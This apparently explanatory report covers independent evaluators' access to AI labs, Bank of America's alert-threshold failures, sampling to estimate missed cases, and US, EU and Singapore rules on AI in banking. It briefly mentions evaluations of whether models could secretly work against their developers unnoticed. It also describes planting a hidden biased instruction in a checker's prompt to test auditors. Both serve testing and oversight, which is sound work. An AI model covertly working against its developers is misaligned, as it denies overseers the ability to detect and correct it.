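In late 2026, the two companies began to let some outsiders search much more deeply. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff would receive access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people received company computers, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

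OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they can examine source code, training data, monitoring systems and earlier versions of a model. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Under the terms quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

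Some researchers consider this much weaker than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have narrow tasks and can't read the company's internal chat. She argues that conversations with staff matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them.

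A bank that buys a model has far less access than any of these evaluators, though it knows more about its own cases.

| | Embedded evaluators | Bank using a supplier's API | Bank running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Yes, if the task requires them | Usually no | Yes |
| Training data | Selected parts | Usually no | Rarely |
| Earlier versions from training | Selected ones | Usually no | Rarely |
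| The bank's rules, prompts and customer files | No | Yes | Yes |

A bank using an API is in much the same position as the team that failed in 2025. It may not be able to use AuditBench's best tools, because a commercial chat service may not let customers supply raw text or the start of an answer. The evaluators' reports can partly make up for this, but an evaluator looking for sabotage inside OpenAI won't discover that a loan checker favours one broker.

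The bank can look for that itself by adapting CrowdStrike's method, taking violations that the checker normally flags and changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the broker, the branch, the customer's nationality or the industry. A verdict that changes repeatedly with one of these details points to a hidden condition. A strong fault shows up in a few runs, so testing more details helps more than repeating each test. With 200 brokers and five violations for each, 1,000 runs would reveal any broker whose applications the checker always clears. Finding a weak effect like the one in DeepSeek's model would still take hundreds of runs for each detail.

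The bank can also test its auditors without training a model, by planting a fault in a prompt. It sets up two copies of the checker and adds an instruction to one copy's prompt, such as to clear every application from a particular broker. The auditors receive both copies but can't see the prompts. Several rounds with different instructions would show how often they find the fault and how often they report one in the unchanged copy. Success would be limited evidence that they could find a behaviour learned in training, but repeated failure would be a good reason not to rely on their reports when they find no fault.

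## Bank of America's automated monitoring and what bank examiners ask

For years, Bank of America reviewed samples of the cases that its money-laundering monitoring had cleared. The bank kept finding activity in those samples that it should have reported, but it didn't change the system's threshold until December 2023.

On 13 October 2026, three US authorities announced penalties against Bank of America totaling about $1.21 billion. FinCEN imposed $1.2 billion, and OFAC added a settlement of $11.6 million over 475 apparent sanctions violations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed $750 million, but IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) explains that this sum counts toward FinCEN's penalty. KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026) reports that the bank admitted willfully violating the Bank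 Secrecy Act, the 1970 law that requires banks to help the government detect money laundering. The admission covers January 2018 to July 2025, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law firm's account of the FinCEN order.

The reported failures involved fixed rules, and nobody has established that a generative model made any of these decisions. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, argue that if rules anyone can read can fail for nearly seven years, AI tools with less readable logic are an even greater risk. Less readable logic does make the cause of a miss harder to find. But the bank discovered its misses by investigating cleared cases, and that method works just as well when nobody can read the system's logic.

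### A threshold of 20 points

The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) describes how the bank's system, Event Processor, collected alerts from automatic rules and from employees, grouped them by customer and gave each group a risk score. A group went to an investigator only if it scored at least 20 points. Alerts in lower-scoring groups expired after 13 months without an investigation. The Commission fined the bank's brokerage subsidiary, Merrill Lynch, $7.5 million for relying on the same system. Merrill settled without admitting the findings.

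If a customer triggers one alert a month and each adds one point, the score levels off at about 13 because old alerts expire as new ones arrive, so the customer could continue for years without an investigation. Legal 500 reports that internal tests repeatedly found high-risk factors that counted for only one point. The threshold originally came from "stakeholder judgment".

To test the threshold, the bank investigated samples of groups that scored below it and recorded what share warranted a suspicious activity report. Just below the threshold, the share was between 38% and 45%. The SEC found that the share was higher in some low-scoring groups than in groups the bank was investigating. The scores therefore ranked some customers in the wrong order, and the bank could have found more suspicious activity with the same number of investigations by correcting the points.

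A 2021 revision instead lowered the points overall. According to Legal 500, the bank presented this as a way to cut the caseload with a "permissible" loss of reports. In 2023, the bank's global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps, and the conclusion of the second test was that the system was "working as intended".

FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026) reports that when the bank finally lowered the threshold, it expected to conduct about 16,000 more investigations a month and to need 750 more employees. That is roughly one investigation per new employee per working day.

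These misses were silent when they happened, but the bank's managers had evidence of them long before the penalty. A bank that samples its cleared cases also needs to decide in advance how many misses would require changing the system.

### Misses that never produced an alert

Sampling low-scoring groups can't reveal activity that never triggered an alert. Event Processor gave only limited coverage to deposits of negotiable instruments, such as cheques and money orders, and the bank didn't distinguish money orders from the rest. Between October 2020 and May 2025, two online car-auction customers received more than 680,000 money orders. These formed about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million in total. Many groups came to just under $3,000, the threshold for identification checks.

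To find such gaps, an auditor can list the bank's products and check which rules monitor each one. The auditor can also sample transactions directly, although misses will be much rarer in that sample than among alerts.

The bank can also use police inquiries to test its monitoring system. For several years, subpoenas, inquiries and other outside events prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. When a subpoena names a customer, the bank can check whether the system had already sent that customer to an investigator. These cases come from an independent source, so using them avoids the mistake of calculating recall only from cases the system flagged. The test is imperfect, because a subpoena doesn't prove guilt and the police may look for some crimes more than others.

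### Reused clearances, zero scores and a queue

Crowley and Priamursky describe two other settings that suppressed warnings. In the first, the system recorded which alerts an analyst had judged to be false alarms. If a later payment triggered an alert matching the same criteria, the system released the payment automatically.

This saves analysts from reviewing the same harmless match every week, but one wrong decision releases every later match. A correct decision can also go out of date. For example, an analyst might clear a payment to a shipping company that merely shares its name with a sanctioned firm. If the sanctioned firm later buys the shipping company, the old clearance would still release payments to it.

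An auditor should therefore review the original decisions as well as the payments. If analysts make 1,000 reusable clearances, two of them wrong, and the system uses each one to release 50 payments, it will release 50,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly. A random sample of 300 payments has only about a 45% chance of including one of those 100. Reviewing all 1,000 original decisions takes more work but gives the auditor a chance to find both mistakes. The bank could also make each clearance expire when the sanctions list or the customer's record changes.

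The second setting gave certain exempt customers zero points for structuring and for risk factors related to cash machines, so no number of these alerts could bring them closer to 20. The customers were probably exempt from the reports on large cash transactions, which US banks don't have to file for some established customers. Such customers have little reason to split up deposits, which may explain the zero, but a criminal could still use one of their accounts.

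An auditor can find both settings by searching the system for automatic closures and zero weights. A language model has no such list of settings, so the auditor would have to look for exempt customers by running counterfactual tests that change the customer's status.

The bank also had too few investigators. In 2024, 200,000 alerts from its systems had no assigned investigator. In December of that year, the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) criticised both the staffing and the thresholds. More than a year later, the bank still had trouble sending suspicious activity to investigators, according to NDTV Profit's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty*.

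A queue delays reports, but managers can count the cases in it. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue by clearing some of those cases without an investigation. A bank that tracks only its backlog could mistake the shorter queue for progress when it is actually missing more cases it should report.

### What the 18% to 44% figure measures

The OCC's October order gives a range of 18% to 44% for the years 2019 to 2023, which two articles that the law firm Lowenstein Sandler published on the same day explain differently. Crowley and Priamursky write that this share of the suspicious activity the system captured never went to an investigator. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) describes it as the share of potentially suspicious activity for which the bank filed no report.

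Under the first reading, the figure is a miss rate, and the system sent investigators between 56% and 82% of the suspicious activity it captured. Under the second, the figure isn't a miss rate, because some potentially suspicious activity turns out to be harmless and needs no report.

The 18% to 44% range also overlaps with the 38% to 45% found just below the threshold, so it may be the share of low-scoring groups that would have warranted a report. The number of misses would then depend on how many low-scoring groups there were. At 30%, for example, 10,000 groups would mean 3,000 misses, and 100,000 would mean 30,000. Quoting the range as the bank's miss rate would be premature until it is clear what it measures.

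### Estimating recall from a sample

Suppose a bank's system clears a million alerts in a year. Investigators confirm that 8,000 of the alerts it flags are suspicious. Reviewers then open a random sample of 3,000 cleared alerts and find that six are suspicious.

estimated misses = 1,000,000 × 6 / 3,000 = 2,000

estimated recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000) = 80%

Another random sample could easily have contained three suspicious alerts or ten. The exact 95% interval for the share of suspicious alerts is 0.073% to 0.435%, or between about 730 and 4,350 misses. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 65% (8,000 / 12,350) to 92% (8,000 / 8,730).

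At ten minutes per alert, this review would take 500 hours. If the bank reviewed 12,000 alerts and found 24 suspicious ones, the estimate would still be 80%, but the range would narrow to between 73% and 86%. The review would then take 2,000 hours, or more than a year of one person's work.

The calculation also assumes the reviewers are always right. If they wrongly judge one harmless alert in 1,000 to be suspicious, about three of the six could be mistakes, so a second reviewer should check each one. Reviewers can also overlook suspicious alerts. The law students who worked without an assistant missed a quarter of the defects in court filings. If the bank's reviewers missed the same share, the estimate would rise to about 2,700 misses and recall would fall to 75%. Reviewers may defer to the system if they know it cleared an alert, so the bank should mix the sample with new alerts.

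### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

The bank can get a better estimate from the same amount of work with stratified sampling. It divides the cleared alerts into groups and takes a separate random sample from each, reviewing a larger share of the alerts in groups where it expects more misses.

Suppose 50,000 of the million cleared alerts scored just below the threshold. The bank reviews 1,000 of those and 2,000 of the others.

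| Score | Cleared alerts | Reviewed | Suspicious | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Lower | 950,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 475 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 31 | 1,975 |

For each stratum, the bank multiplies the number of cleared alerts by the share of suspicious alerts in that stratum's sample, then adds the results to estimate the total misses. If it pooled the samples, it would find 31 suspicious alerts in 3,000 and estimate more than 10,000 misses. That estimate would be too high because the pooled sample contains far too many alerts from just below the threshold.

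At miss rates like these, the stratified sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 6,600 alerts. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower stratum, where finding one suspicious alert in a sample of 2,000 is compatible with anywhere from about 12 to 2,650 misses. A bank that reviews only the alerts just below its threshold learns nothing about this stratum.

A much smaller sample is enough when misses are common. Bank of America's figures of around 40% would suggest that 12 of 30 low-scoring groups warranted a report. The exact confidence interval would then be 23% to 59%, and even 23% would be hard to defend.

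If a language model closes alerts, the bank could stratify them by the language of the customer's file or by whether the model's searches found any records. The model's stated confidence is less useful, because models can report high confidence in wrong answers.

### Reopening the old cases

By reviewing a sample, the bank can estimate how many cases it missed, but it finds only a few of them. In the first example, reviewers identify six suspicious alerts and leave about 2,000 others in the archive. To find those, the bank needs a lookback, in which it investigates every past case that a known fault could have affected.

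After Bank of America lowered its threshold, a lookback found nearly 8,900 missed suspicious activity reports covering almost $4 billion. Such reports don't prove that the customers committed crimes.

The total number of missed reports may be much higher. The bank expected its new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month. If one in ten led to a report, that would be 1,600 reports a month, so the lookback found less than six months' worth, although the old threshold had been in use for at least three and a half years. This estimate is rough because the one-in-ten rate is invented and one report can cover several groups. FinCEN has required the bank to have a third party review past transactions for suspicious activity the bank may still have missed.

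Under the OCC's 2024 order, an independent consultant first determines whether the bank's repairs to its monitoring system work. Those findings then guide a lookback, a review of whether the bank should file reports on activity it didn't report earlier. The review includes cases in which the bank noticed suspicious activity but didn't properly justify not reporting it. The consultant also has to list every recommendation the bank rejected, with the bank's reasons. A separate lookback covers negotiable instruments.

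The consultants must send their reports, including drafts, directly to the OCC's examiner as well as to the bank. This makes it harder for managers to replace an unwelcome result by ordering another test.

A lookback is easier with fixed rules than with a language model. If the threshold was wrong, the bank can list every group that scored below 20. If a model tends to miss names in one script, or relies too heavily on reassuring notes from earlier analysts, no exact rule identifies the affected cases. The bank would have to search for them by script or by note, then sample the remaining cases to check that the search was broad enough. It also needs records of the evidence and instructions the model received, because the customer file may have changed since the decision.

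### Guidance that left out generative models

US bank supervisors publish guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. The main text dated from 2011, and a 2021 statement dealt specifically with systems for detecting money laundering. In its 2024 order, the OCC referred Bank of America to both.

In April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced the 2011 guidance, and the OCC also withdrew the 2021 statement. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance can therefore apply to a conventional scoring model that a bank uses to triage money-laundering alerts, but not to a language model that replaces it. The OCC (2026) said the agencies planned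 to request information about banks' use of such AI.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. It covers generative and agentic AI under the government's preferred term, "super intelligence". National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the framework's 16 components, which fall under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

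The middle column below summarises four of the framework's points, as reported in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (National Law Review and Steptoe, 2026). The last column, which isn't part of the framework, suggests how a bank could apply each point to alert triage.

| Subject | What examiners may consider | A way to apply it to closed alerts |
|---|---|---|
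| Testing | Whether the bank tests its controls | Plant known laundering cases and count how many the model closes |
| Records | Whether someone could reconstruct the AI's significant actions | Save the evidence, instructions and model version for closed alerts as well as escalated ones |
| Human oversight | Whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene | Give reviewers time to investigate closed alerts and the power to reopen them |
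| Validation | Whether a one-off validation is enough when outputs vary or the system changes | Repeat the tests on a schedule and after every known change |

The framework lists updates, new prompts and changes by outside suppliers among the reasons a single validation may not be enough. Changes of this kind on a supplier's side caused Claude's server faults in 2025.

Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight was effective. These records are weak evidence by themselves, because a reviewer who approved 10,000 closures and reversed none may have stopped reading them.

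### Four risk tiers

The four risk tiers in the OCC's framework are only illustrations. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the lowest tier covers tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data. The highest covers partly or fully autonomous uses that could have a large effect on consumers or finances. The OCC provides no scoring formula and doesn't assign fixed controls to each tier.

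A system's risk depends on what it is allowed to do as well as on its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may also consider how serious a decision is and whether the bank can reverse it.

Reversibility, the last factor, is hard to judge for a closed alert. The bank can reopen the alert at any time, but it will do so only if someone discovers the mistake, and by then the money may be gone. A bank classifying a triage model should therefore consider both whether it could undo a wrong closure and how likely it is to notice one.

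### Flexibility or no standard

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC says it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks therefore don't have to sample their cleared alerts or keep misses below a set rate under the framework. Crowell & Moring note that an examiner can't issue a formal criticism, known as a "matter requiring attention", solely because a bank departs from the framework. But existing law still applies, and a bank may violate the Bank Secrecy Act if its AI mishandles money-laundering alerts.

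Supporters of the OCC's approach can point to its flexibility. Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as technology-neutral. Examiners apply the risk practices banks already have and look more closely at uses that could do more harm. A detailed rule written for today's language models could soon be outdated, and a small bank with one drafting tool doesn't need the same tests as a large bank that lets a model close alerts.

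The opposing view is that banks can't tell how much testing is enough. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argued that the April guidance left many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for bankers to sort out. The November framework gives banks a better idea of what examiners may ask but doesn't specify which answers would be acceptable.

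The Bank of America case partly supports each side. The 1970 law was broad enough for FinCEN to impose a $1.2 billion penalty without a specific rule about point scores, and the 2011 written guidance on models didn't prevent the failure, though it was in force throughout the period covered by the bank's admissions. But the general duty to monitor customers didn't lead to a quick correction either. Requiring the bank to send its sampling results to examiners each year might have led to one, because an examiner who saw that 40% of low-scoring groups warranted reports could have demanded an explanation.

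According to Legal 500, FinCEN criticized the bank for having no objective tolerance for false negatives for most of the period. That criticism comes close to a usable standard, since a bank can set a tolerance for itself. If the limit is 10% of suspicious alerts, the system in the example with 8,000 confirmed cases may miss at most 889 among the million cleared alerts. By the rule of three, the bank would have to review about 3,400 random clearances and find no misses to show that it meets the limit. If it found even one, it would need a larger sample. Managers can use the same calculation to see how many clearances they would have to review to verify the limit they choose.

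### Credit scoring and fraud detection in Europe, and Singapore's draft

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead imposes legal duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or gives them a credit score, but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. High-risk systems must have risk management, logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

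The distinction makes sense if the main purpose is to protect individuals from unfair treatment, since a wrong credit score can keep someone from getting a loan. It does less to prevent silent failures, which are more likely in fraud detection because a criminal whom the system wrongly clears won't complain. The credit category also covers only individuals, so a checker for corporate loans like the one at Erste Bank would probably fall outside it.

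Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Under the draft, financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by potential impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would test systems before use and monitor them afterwards. Unlike the EU's list, the draft doesn't exclude fraud detection, and a model that closes alerts without review would rate highly for reliance. But the draft doesn't set a maximum miss rate, so each firm would have to choose its own.
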